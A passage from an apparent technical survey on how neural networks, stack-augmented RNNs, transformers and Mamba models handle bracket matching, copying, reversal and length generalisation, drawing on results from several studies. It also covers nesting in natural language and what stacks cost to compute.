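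Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues scored the transformers on choosing the right kind of closing bracket, which depends on the most recent bracket that is still open (the one that would be on top of a stack), not on the depth. The transformers used attention to find that bracket. At a closing bracket, the second layer placed at least 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection, accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

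Such a transformer behaves like a stack without storing one. Every earlier symbol remains available, and the transformer searches for the right one each time instead of popping the symbols above it.

The result of an intervention also depends on where researchers make it. Sharma and colleagues found that removing their probes' directions from the transformer's general-purpose vectors had little effect. But removing the same directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes reduced the attention on the matching bracket by 78 to 89 percentage points. The transformer was therefore probably using this information to find the bracket, although the first intervention didn't reveal it.

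Different networks can learn different mechanisms. One transformer that Sharma and colleagues trained from different initial weights was about as accurate as the others, but it used its first layer to find the matching bracket.

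## Handling longer inputs without a stack

A transformer can match brackets without a stack because it keeps vectors for every symbol it has read, so its memory grows with the input, as a stack does. A stack may therefore be only one of several ways to handle longer inputs. The alternatives either give the network another kind of growing memory or change how it learns to use a fixed-size memory.

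### Copying by looking up the context

Jelassi and colleagues compared transformers with fixed-state models on copying. Their lower bound for fixed-state models applies the counting proof to copying. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy almost all random strings, with a width that grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

In this method, the transformer searches the input for the last n symbols it has written and outputs the symbol that follows them there. For example, if n is 3 and the transformer has just written *wer* while copying *qwerty*, it outputs *t*. The first layer turns each group of n neighbouring symbols into a single vector, and the second searches for a match.

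The method can fail if the same group of n symbols occurs twice in the input. For a random string of L symbols over an alphabet of D, the chance of this is below L²/Dⁿ, so a slightly larger n allows much longer strings. But for any fixed n, repeats become likely once the string is long enough. With 26 letters and n = 5, about 4% of random 1,000-letter strings contain a repeated group, and about half of random 4,000-letter strings do.

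Nearly the same method would work for reversal. The transformer would search for the last n symbols in the opposite order and output the symbol that comes before them.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters each, and an LSTM with about 40 million, the largest they managed to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model, and the LSTM did not learn the task. To test length generalisation, they trained all the models on strings of up to 50 letters until the models copied them perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The share of strings that Mamba and the LSTM copied without error dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. A random string of 100 letters carries about 470 bits, which would fit into fifteen 32-bit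 numbers, so Mamba had not run out of memory.

The transformers declined more gradually, at a rate that depended on their positional encoding, which conveys the order of the symbols. The best encoding limited some attention heads (the separate lookups within a layer) to the last few symbols and let others search the whole input regardless of distance. The transformer with this encoding, which suits the lookup method, was almost perfect at 1,000 letters.

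Jelassi and colleagues tested whether this transformer used the method by planting repeated groups of letters in the input. Groups of up to four letters made little difference, but groups of five or more lowered accuracy. The transformer had apparently learned to match about five letters at a time.

Another of their tasks varies how much the model must remember without changing the length of the input. The model receives a short key and a long string, and must output the symbols that follow the key in the string. If the key comes last, the model has to store the whole string, and the fixed-state models did poorly beyond the training length of 30. If the key comes first, the model only has to remember the key and watch for it, and the same models generalised perfectly.

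The difference also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia transformers and Mamba models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba models predict text slightly better than transformers of the same size.

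### Finding the right symbol

To generalise to longer inputs, a network must find the right symbol as well as keep every symbol. The transformer in Delétang and colleagues' benchmark failed at reversal even though it kept the whole input.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, distinguish two ways to find the next symbol when copying. One matches the recent context, as in Jelassi and colleagues' construction, and fails when passages repeat. The other uses position, so it writes the 70th symbol by retrieving the 70th symbol of the input. This is always correct but awkward for a transformer, because most positional encodings represent the distance between two symbols. In copying, that distance depends on the length of the string, so training on short strings does not cover the distances that occur in long ones.

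Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with such an encoding cannot copy all binary strings of up to five symbols. A two-layer transformer can, even for long strings, but training doesn't reliably find this solution. Transformers trained on uniformly random strings of up to 100 symbols copied new strings of that kind perfectly, but did poorly on strings in which one symbol was more common, which contain more repeats. Training on the second kind fixed this, but with standard encodings the transformers still failed on longer strings. Their attention patterns suggested that they used a mixture of the two methods.

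Wen and colleagues encode each symbol's position as a row and a column, starting a new row after every line break. If the copy starts on a new line, each copied symbol is directly below its original, however long the string is. A one-layer transformer with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, copied strings about 1,000 times as long without error.

The encoding makes copying easy by building in the right order of access, much as a queue does. It would not make reversal easy, because the first output symbol has to come from the last input column.

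### Exposing a recurrent network to unfamiliar states

Recurrent networks with a fixed-size state can fail on long inputs for a reason unrelated to capacity. Models such as Mamba-2 often predict text worse once the input exceeds the training length. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose that this happens because the models have never learned what to do in the states that arise beyond that length. Training normally starts each text with a state of zeros, so a model trained on 2,048-token texts encounters only states that can arise within 2,048 steps. In one Mamba-2 model, the spread of the values in the state almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

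They tested this by training three Mamba-2 models further with different starting states. The texts stayed at the original training length, except in the last method, which cuts longer texts into chunks. The table shows how well the models predicted text of up to 32,000 tokens after 100 extra steps, about 0.02% of the original training.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
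|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still failed | Still failed |
| Noise with the mean and spread of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still failed |
| Final state from an unrelated text | Generalised | Generalised | Generalised |
| Final state from the previous chunk of the same text | Generalised | Generalised | Generalised |

With 500 extra steps, the third method extended generalisation from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Because the starting state came from an unrelated text, the models cannot have improved by learning connections across longer texts. This supports the explanation that they lacked practice with realistic states. The repaired models had even larger state values at almost every position, so large values were not in themselves the problem.

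The gains varied with how much the models had to remember. In one task, the model had to find a five-digit passkey hidden in a long text. After training on 2,048-token examples with matched noise as the starting state, the 780-million-parameter model had perfect accuracy at 256,000 tokens. But the task only requires remembering five digits, or about 17 bits, however long the text is.

Copying was much harder. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained small Mamba-2 models from scratch on strings of 50 to 100 symbols and tested them on strings of 300. Starting the models from the final states of other sequences raised the share of correct symbols from 27% to 47%, but they were still far from having learned a general way to copy.

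None of these methods can raise the limit on how much information the memory can hold, because they change only the weights, and the counting proof holds for any weights. The methods can only help a model use more of the capacity it already has. Plenty of capacity was probably unused in the copying test, since 300 random letters would carry only about 1,400 bits.

### Hiding the size of the memory

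In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) give a more general explanation of unfamiliar states that also covers stacks and tapes. They distinguish two kinds of information a network might use to make decisions. A coordinate, such as a position or a count, keeps taking new values as inputs get longer. A coincidence is whether two things are the same, which has only two possible answers however long the input is.

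He and Wu prove that if a network's decisions depend on a coordinate, then for any training length, another network gives the same answers on every training input but a different answer on some longer input. The training data therefore cannot determine which network is learned. If the decisions depend only on coincidences and a fixed set of symbols and states, the number of possible situations is finite, and short inputs can cover them all.

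A stack fits the second case as long as the controller receives the top item but not the stack's height. For reversal, He and Wu count eight situations, which depend on whether the network is reading input or producing output, the current symbol, and the symbol it retrieves. All eight occur in strings of one or two symbols. A tape works the same way, since a Turing machine's next move depends on the symbol under the head and not on the head's position. An LSTM controller can violate the condition because its counters are coordinates of its state.

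He and Wu built a memory on this principle. At every step, it stores a record labelled with the current values of several counters. The controller can move the counters or reset them to zero, but it doesn't receive their values. It receives only the latest record stored when a counter had its current value. To reverse 001, the controller moves a counter through 1, 2 and 3 as the network reads the string, then back through 3, 2 and 1 as it produces the output, retrieving 1, 0 and 0. To copy the string, the controller returns the counter to the start and moves it forward again. The memory can therefore act as a stack or allow copying, depending on how the controller moves the counters.

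Only the machine's controller, a gated recurrent network with 256 units, was trained, using Delétang and colleagues' 15 tasks at lengths of up to 40. Of the machine's 30 runs that learned the training lengths, 27 generalised to lengths of 41 to 500. Of the LSTM runs that learned the training lengths, 12 of 19 generalised, all on tasks that need only a finite set of states. None of the 19 transformer runs that learned the training lengths generalised. The machine solved five tasks that neither the LSTMs nor the transformers solved, including reversal, duplication and binary addition.

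The counters wrap around, so the memory has a limited range. With the counters used in training, two moments 2,310 moves apart are indistinguishable. But the controller never receives the counter values, so the researchers could replace the counters with larger ones after training, much as Delétang and colleagues enlarged their stack. Controllers trained on strings of at most five symbols then reversed a million symbols without error.

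Further experiments tested what happens when the principle is broken:

- **Blurred lookup:** When the memory averaged records from nearby counter values, all runs still learned the training lengths. At length 500, accuracy on the tasks that need memory fell to between 48% and 71%. This resembles the blur in a superposition stack, where the reading can depend on how many actions came before.
- **A visible step count:** When the controller also received the number of the current step, it ignored the number on reversal and duplication and generalised perfectly. On modular arithmetic, which needs no external memory, it used the number, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. A coordinate therefore makes a wrong rule possible, but training doesn't always choose it.
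- **Too little training data:** Controllers trained on binary addition with up to ten symbols learned a rule that failed on longer sums, although He and Wu calculate that nine symbols cover every situation. With up to twenty, they scored at least 97.5% on lengths of 41 to 500.

The theory explains when a learned procedure will carry over to longer inputs, but not whether training will find it. No run learned nested arithmetic or equation solving, even at the training lengths, though He and Wu show that their memory is sufficient for both. They also allowed up to six attempts per run, so the results give little information about how often a single attempt succeeds. Their memory is external and grows with the input, so the results don't show that a recurrent network can do without a stack or a similar external memory.

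*MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) puts a similar idea inside a transformer. Each symbol's position depends on the symbols before it. On strings with two kinds of bracket, the model learned to move one way for an opening bracket and the opposite way for its closing partner, with a separate dimension for each kind. A matched pair therefore returns it to its position before the pair opened. Position alone does not give the order of the open brackets, since ([ and [( lead to the same place, but the model can also use attention to look up the brackets themselves.

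Rambaud and colleagues trained a one-layer model on strings of 32 brackets nested up to four deep. It predicted the valid next brackets almost perfectly on strings four times as long and, in a separate test, on strings nested up to twelve deep. The comparison transformers needed a second layer to learn the training strings and did not generalize beyond them. In place of a separate stack, the model uses its moving position as a stack pointer and attention as the growing memory.

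### Deeper or longer

Longer strings and deeper nesting are different tests, and improving performance on one can worsen performance on the other. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained networks on expressions of at most 12 tokens to judge whether arithmetic expressions such as id + (id × id) were well formed. One of the networks was a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours' values. The grid has a row and a column for every token, so its memory grows with the input, but it is not a stack.

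After ordinary training, the automaton was perfect on expressions of 1,000 tokens without brackets, but it failed when brackets were nested two deep. Most of the well-formed training expressions had little or no nesting. When Wei made about 30% of the training examples two to four levels deep, the automaton handled ten levels in expressions that contained only nesting, but it generalised less well to greater lengths. A two-layer transformer showed the same trade-off:

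| Test of the transformer | Ordinary training | With more nested examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest depth handled | 1 | 7 |
| No nesting, 100 tokens | 100% | 74.5% |
| No nesting, 500 tokens | 100% | 82% |
| No nesting, 1,000 tokens | 100% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the tests without nesting. Wei concludes that the trade-off comes from the training procedure, since it appears in two very different designs.

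A network could get the perfect scores at 1,000 tokens without remembering any open brackets. An expression without brackets is well formed if it alternates between *id* and an operator and starts and ends with *id*, which a small finite automaton can check. This weakens the scores as evidence of abilities beyond those of any finite-state machine, which is how Wei interprets them.

The trade-off also suggests that the networks did not learn a stack-like procedure, because such a procedure would handle both long and deep expressions with the same pushes and pops. The training limit of 12 tokens may partly explain the trade-off. Five levels of brackets around a single *id* take up 11 tokens, so training could not include expressions that were both deep and long. Wei did not test whether longer training examples would remove the trade-off.

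### Combining symbols in pairs

For regular languages, a network can generalise well without memory that grows with the input. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, replace the step-by-step update with a tree. Their network merges each pair of neighbouring symbols into one vector, then keeps merging neighbouring vectors in pairs until one remains. An input of 500 symbols takes nine rounds, so no symbol's information has to pass through hundreds of updates.

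This works for regular languages because a fixed amount of information is enough to summarise any stretch of the input. To check whether a string has an odd number of 1s, for example, the network only needs to track whether each stretch has an odd or even number, and the same merging rule applies at every level. Pert and colleagues trained the network on 21 regular tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols. On lengths of 41 to 500, it scored 100% on 18 of the tasks.

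The other three tasks used one kind of bracket with a maximum depth of six, eight or twelve, and the scores were between 96.0% and 98.5%. Training on longer strings raised the scores to at least 99.9%. Short strings rarely contain the combinations of partly open stretches that occur in long ones, so the shorter training strings included too few of them.

The method cannot reverse sequences of arbitrary length, because the final vector has a fixed size. Pert and colleagues also tested nested list operations, such as finding the maximum of several values when some of those values are results of other operations. The training inputs had up to 40 symbols and three levels of nesting. On inputs of length 101 to 200 with five levels of nesting, the network scored about 39% to 42%. All the other models they tested also got worse on longer inputs.

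### Current language models and written steps

Exact copying remains a problem even for large language models. In 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on binary strings of roughly 128 to 4,000 symbols and on lists of 200 to 500 data points. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs that were well within their context windows, and accuracy was often well below 50% on the longer ones. The researchers chose inputs with many repeated passages. In a separate test on strings of 1,000 symbols, accuracy fell when they made the strings more repetitive, as would be expected if the models copy by matching context.

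For brackets, the evidence comes from older and smaller models. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, could tell if sequences of up to 500 brackets were correctly nested. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length towards a minimum level, as it would if each additional bracket carried the same risk of a mistake. Larger models could handle longer sequences, but this length grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

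Models can also use the shortcuts seen in earlier recognition tests to answer yes-or-no questions about brackets, so *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) instead tests models on which symbols may come next.

Laber and colleagues did not compare these results with answers given without written reasoning. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) made such a comparison on a different task, in which a model has to work out an order from statements about what is in front of or behind what. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low increased accuracy by 20.6 percentage points. Even with high effort, however, the model was unreliable on much longer chains, scoring 94.0% on one version of the problems and 65.0% on an equivalent version. None of these studies measured reversal, so it remains unclear how much written steps help a current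 model reverse a long string.

Some benefit is likely because a transformer can look back at what it has written. It could write out the list of open brackets after each symbol and then use only the latest list, but it would risk making an error each time it copied the list. Numbering the symbols might work better for reversal, since the numbers would distinguish passages that otherwise look the same.

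Writing notes gives a recurrent network with a fixed-size state more computing steps but does not add memory. Unless something feeds the text back in, the network can use its earlier notes only if they are still in its state.

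## Results on natural language

Reversal and bracket matching are simplified versions of the nesting in human language, where phrases sit inside other phrases. If a stack helps a network with nesting, it might also help it predict text or learn grammar. How much it could help depends partly on how deeply real sentences nest.

### How deep sentences go

Centre-embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, is the kind of nesting that needs memory. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the example "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated". After *artist*, neither of the two subjects has its verb yet, and the verbs then appear in the reverse order of their subjects, like closing brackets.

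*Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analysed 119 genuine multiple centre-embeddings from seven European languages. In writing, none went deeper than three levels, and in speech multiple centre-embedding was practically absent. Textbook sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" did not occur.

Clauses can be nested more deeply at the end of a sentence, as in "the dog that chased the cat that killed the rat". *Multiple final embedding of clauses* reports that English, Finnish, German and Swedish texts rarely exceed three levels in simple styles or five in complex ones, and that each extra level is about seven times rarer than the one before. But these clauses need little memory, because nothing in the outer clause is left to finish once the inner one begins, so a stack could discard the outer clause.

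Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, found no sharp limit on the depth of clausal embedding in automatically parsed text from 17 languages. Deeper embeddings were rarer, but their frequency fell more slowly than exponentially. This doesn't contradict Karlsson, because the study counted central and final embeddings together. Some of the deepest cases seemed to come from garbled text, such as badly processed tables.

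A more direct measure is the size of the stack that a parser needs. A left-corner parser processes a sentence in an order that makes its stack grow mainly with centre-embedding. Using this method, *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) found that a stack depth of three covers 99% of words in most languages. Arabic was an exception, with only 57.6% of sentences staying within that depth.

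Schuler (2011) reports in *Effects of Filler-gap Dependencies on Working Memory Requirements for Parsing* that a store of four elements is enough to reconstruct the structure of over 99.9% of the *Wall Street Journal* sentences in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. Schuler, AbdelRahman and colleagues chose such a small store in *Broad-Coverage Parsing Using Human-Like Memory Constraints* because human short-term memory may hold only three or four distinct items. Van Schijndel, Exley and Schuler (2013) built a parser with a similarly shallow memory that was as accurate on newspaper text as a state-of-the-art parser of another design.

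An ordinary recurrent network can hold a memory of this size. Four items from a vocabulary of 100,000 words take up about 66 bits, a tiny fraction of a 256-unit hidden state's nominal capacity, and Hewitt and colleagues showed by construction that a small LSTM can manage them as a stack. The counting argument therefore gives no reason to expect a recurrent network to fail on the nesting in ordinary sentences.

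### What a stack could still contribute

Trained networks nevertheless fail on centre-embedding. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which people and networks both got worse as the embedding deepened. People stayed above chance, while the accuracy of LSTMs collapsed. An LSTM has enough memory for the nesting, so the failure more likely comes from what it learned.

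The remaining argument for stacks is about inductive bias, a network's tendency to learn one rule when several fit its training data. A stack might make a network more likely to learn rules about phrases, where it might otherwise learn rules about word positions.

DuSell also argues for nondeterministic stacks in particular, on the grounds that ordinary sentences are often ambiguous. In "Mary saw a man in the park with a telescope", the telescope could belong to the man or the park, or Mary could be looking through it. A nondeterministic stack could keep track of all three analyses at once.

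### Predicting newspaper text

Researchers usually score language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word in nats. A model with a perplexity of 120 has the same average loss as a uniform guess among 120 words that include the correct one.

Yogatama and colleagues found in 2018 that an LSTM with a superposition stack had lower perplexity than a plain LSTM with about as many parameters. In two rounds of experiments on the Penn Treebank, DuSell reproduced this result and also tested nondeterministic stacks. The controllers were LSTMs, most with 256 units. For each design, DuSell trained ten networks with randomly chosen training settings and kept the one with the lowest perplexity on validation text.

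| Network | Test perplexity, first round | Test perplexity, second round |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 256 units | 120.95 | 125.90 |
| Superposition stack that stores hidden states | 115.35 | 121.05 |
| Superposition stack that stores learned vectors | 117.93 | 120.74 |
| Best nondeterministic stack without vectors | 116.46 | 120.19 |
| Best nondeterministic stack with vectors | – | 120.12 |

In the second round, the best stack beat the LSTM by 5.8 perplexity points. But an LSTM of the same size had scored 5 points better in the first round, within a point of the best stack's second-round result. Adding two units to the first-round LSTM lowered its perplexity from 120.95 to 118.20. With only ten runs per design, differences of this size can arise by chance. The table also favours the nondeterministic stacks, because it lists the best of several sizes, and many of the other sizes did worse than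 the LSTM in the first round.

Superposition stacks may still offer a small benefit, since they beat the 256-unit LSTM in both rounds and in Yogatama and colleagues' experiments. There is little evidence that nondeterminism helped. A vector stack with only one state and one stack symbol, which is nearly a superposition stack, reached 120.45.

None of these stacks could grow with the text. The superposition stack had ten cells, and the nondeterministic stack could return to an item only within 35 steps of pushing it. DuSell needed a limit of this kind because language models process the whole collection as one long sequence. The experiments therefore compare different kinds of fixed-size memory and do not test longer inputs.

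Lower perplexity did not come with better scores on grammar tests either. DuSell tested the first-round networks on the suites from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, which check whether a model assigns certain words lower probability where the grammar makes them less expected. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 256-unit LSTM scored 0.433, the networks with superposition stacks scored 0.387 and 0.431, and those with nondeterministic stacks scored between 0.386 and 0.471. Some LSTMs that DuSell had discarded because of their perplexity scored higher than any of these.

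One of the suites tests centre-embedding by swapping the verbs, as in "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". Guessing would score 50% on average. The 256-unit LSTM scored 48%, the superposition stacks 46% and 48%, and the nondeterministic stacks between 34% and 61%. According to *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, the suite reuses 28 sentence pairs with a single level of embedding. A second version of each pair brings the total to 56 comparisons, so guessing would often score between 37% and 63%. Even the best score, 61%, is therefore not clear evidence that a network can handle a single centre-embedding.

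The training text may partly explain this, since it keeps only 10,000 word types and masks the rest. Transformers may also benefit more from stacks than LSTMs do. DuSell and Cotterell cite a 2024 result by DuSell and Chiang in which a transformer with a nondeterministic stack predicted the Penn Treebank better than a plain transformer with more parameters.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

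DuSell and Cotterell tested inductive bias directly by training networks on sentences that fit two rules, then testing them on sentences where the rules disagree. In their main task, the network turns a statement into a question, such as "my raven does change" into "does my raven change?" One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which requires working out the sentence's structure. The other moves the first auxiliary, whatever its role.

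The rules give different results for "my raven that doesn't sleep does change". The hierarchical rule produces "does my raven that doesn't sleep change?", and the linear rule produces "doesn't my raven that sleep does change?" Children consistently follow the hierarchical rule, and linguists have long debated whether they hear enough examples like this one to learn the rule from experience alone.

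The 100,000 training examples included questions as well as statements that the network had to copy unchanged. Relative clauses could follow the subject in the statements but never in the questions. The 10,000 generalisation examples were all questions with a relative clause after the subject. They therefore tested a new combination of familiar elements rather than longer sentences or deeper nesting.

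Three other tasks worked in the same way:

- **German questions:** the rules are the same as in English.
- **Tense:** the network changes the past tense to the present, and the verb must agree either with its subject or with the most recent noun. "Some newts by our yak did smile" becomes "some newts by our yak do smile" under the hierarchical rule and "does smile" under the linear one.
- **Passive:** the network moves either the object or the second noun to the front. The two differ when the subject contains another noun, as in "her yak by her zebras amused her newt".

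DuSell and Cotterell tested simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers with no stack, a superposition stack or a nondeterministic stack. They sized every model to about 200,000 parameters and trained five networks of each type. Their score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so a model that scores 32% would produce that answer about a third of the time.

The recurrent networks mostly failed even on new English examples of the same kinds as in training, so their bias could hardly be tested. On these examples, the simple RNN scored 46.5% without a stack and at most 2.7% with one. The LSTM scored 0.3% without a stack and 11.8% with the best one. DuSell and Cotterell suggest that the fixed-size hidden state kept the networks from copying the input. But the state's nominal capacity can hardly be the limit, since even 20 words from a vocabulary of 100 carry only about 130 bits.

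A more likely reason the stacks didn't help is that the output mostly repeats the input in its original order, which suits a queue better than a stack. In some cases a stack even seemed to hinder training. On the passive task, the simple RNN scored 92.6% on ordinary test examples without a stack and between 53.7% and 84.8% with one. The main exception was German questions, where a nondeterministic stack connected directly to the output raised the LSTM's score from 23.4% to 64.8%.

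All the transformers learned the training tasks almost perfectly, so their results show which rule they tended to follow. The table gives the mean scores for the hierarchical rule. The scores in the first column are based on the whole output, and those in the other columns only on the word or feature that distinguishes the rules.

| Transformer | English question, whole output | English question, first word | German question, first word | Tense, main verb | Passive, second word |
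|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.5% | 64.5% | 86.8% | 14.5% | 52.6% |
| One superposition stack | 3.9% | 32.5% | 99.9% | 37.0% | 56.5% |
| Two superposition stacks | 16.1% | 69.7% | 99.6% | 12.8% | 75.8% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 73.2% | 100% | 47.6% | 61.2% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 86.2% | 97.9% | 16.7% | 56.9% |

The clearest gain is on whole English questions, where one nondeterministic stack raised the score from 0.5% to 31.8%. The gain on the first word is much less certain because scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 25 points without a stack and 15 with the stack. One superposition stack halved the first-word score. The passive results varied even more between runs, with standard deviations of 31 to 46 points.

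On German questions, the plain transformer was already biased towards the hierarchical rule, and no transformer produced the whole output correctly more than 0.4% of the time. On the tense task, the transformer was still slightly biased towards the linear rule even with the best stack. Stacks gave almost no benefit on a second version of the tense task, which used ordinary verb forms instead of *do*. The plain transformer followed the hierarchical rule 8.6% of the time, and the stack transformers did so between 4.8% and 10.1% of the time.

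In a second version of the English question task, two nondeterministic stacks raised the first-word score from 38.2% to 75.6%. DuSell and Cotterell also ran a German passive task but left it out of their main results. Its test sentences put the second noun in a different grammatical case than the training sentences did, so they did not properly fit the linear rule.

### The same bias from the training data

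Methods other than stacks can also encourage hierarchical rules. DuSell and Cotterell list earlier results for the English question task. In these results, transformers that other researchers kept training long after they had mastered the training data put the right word first about 75% to 92% of the time, and a network that received the correct parse trees did so 99% of the time. But an LSTM variant that imitates a stack of limited depth reached only 5%, so a stack-like design does not guarantee a preference for hierarchical rules.

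*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that training on centre-embedded sentences makes language models more likely to learn hierarchical rules. In these sentences another noun comes between a subject and its verb, so a model can't rely on nearby words to predict the verb. Without centre-embedding, English clauses branch only to the right, and rules based on word order work better.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained transformers on artificial strings before ordinary text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as a model trained only on ordinary text, and it did better on tests of grammar.

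Hu and colleagues compared several artificial languages in experiments with a smaller model. Training on correctly nested strings with 64 kinds of bracket helped more than training on the same amount of extra natural text, while training on random strings did harm. Strings in which brackets of different kinds may cross, as in ([{])}, helped most. These strings require counters rather than a stack, so the benefit did not depend on strict last-in, first-out order. They think the best languages combine nested or crossing dependencies with rules that transformers can learn and generalise to longer strings.

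### Stacks in larger language models

In *STACKTRANS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) added superposition stacks to much larger transformers. They trained their main model, which has 360 million parameters, on about a trillion tokens. They also trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 80 billion tokens each, and report lower loss than for plain transformers of the same size.

The main model averaged 44.3 on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. SmolLM2, a transformer of the same size, averaged 40.3, and the 1.1-billion-parameter OLMo averaged 38.7. However, these models had different training data. Most of the lead over SmolLM2 also comes from one benchmark, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the main model scored 33.6 and SmolLM2 scored 3.2. Without GSM8K, their averages are 45.7 and 45.0. Qwen2.5, a transformer without a stack, scored 33.4 on GSM8K.

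Zhang and colleagues' controls are better evidence, because they trained the models in that comparison on about 20 billion tokens under the same conditions:

| Model | Perplexity on one set of texts | Perplexity on another |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 34.38 | 25.33 |
| With stacks | 32.89 | 24.50 |
| With queues instead | 35.14 | 25.97 |
| With stacks that only push | 39.02 | 27.13 |

The stacks lowered perplexity by 3% to 4%. Queues and push-only stacks raised it, so the gain does not come simply from adding parameters or memory. The published figures are not entirely consistent. The push-only model's average loss on the first set is 4.032, which would normally mean a perplexity of at least 56.

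These gains also probably have little to do with nested sentences, because the stack carries nothing over from one word to the next. If it ran through the text from left to right, it would have to finish with one word before starting the next, and the model could not process all the words at once during training. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by running the stack through the layers of the network, separately for each word, so that an early layer can push its result and a later layer can pop it.

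The size of this stack therefore depends on the network's design and does not grow with the input, and the order of its items reflects the order of the layers. The transformer still has to connect the words of a sentence through attention. When the model solved arithmetic problems, its early layers mostly pushed and its later layers popped more, which suggests that the stack passed intermediate results from one part of the network to another.

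Zhang and colleagues tested longer inputs only on Delétang and colleagues' artificial tasks. After training on lengths of up to 40, a small five-layer model scored 100% on reversal at lengths of up to 500, compared with 55% for a plain transformer. A stack that starts afresh at every symbol could not have stored those strings, so either the stack carried over between symbols or the improvement had another cause. They did not train on short passages of ordinary text and test on longer ones, so the language results do not measure length generalisation.

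### What makes stacks expensive

The main practical obstacle is word-by-word updating, which Zhang and colleagues avoided. A transformer can process every position of a training text in parallel, because each layer needs only the results of the layer below. A stack that is updated at each token needs 4,096 successive updates for a passage of 4,096 tokens, however many processors are available. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs have the same problem.

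Memory is the second obstacle, especially with nondeterministic stacks. With DuSell's 35-step limit, their running time and memory grow linearly with the length of the text, but both still rise steeply with the size of the automaton. In the first version, doubling the numbers of states and stack symbols multiplied the worst-case running time by 128 and the memory by 16. Even after a later speed-up, the largest automata in the Penn Treebank experiments had four states with five stack symbols, or one state with 29.

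Running the stack through the layers takes much less computation. In tests without the usual speed optimisations, Zhang and colleagues measured 16% more training time, 9% more time to produce output and 12% more memory than for a plain transformer. They kept these increases small by compressing what the stacks store. With full-sized vectors, training took 3.8 times as long as for the plain transformer.

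The same design makes a 7-billion-parameter model feasible, but it removes the link from one word to the next. DuSell's Penn Treebank networks keep that link and have about 5.7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many.
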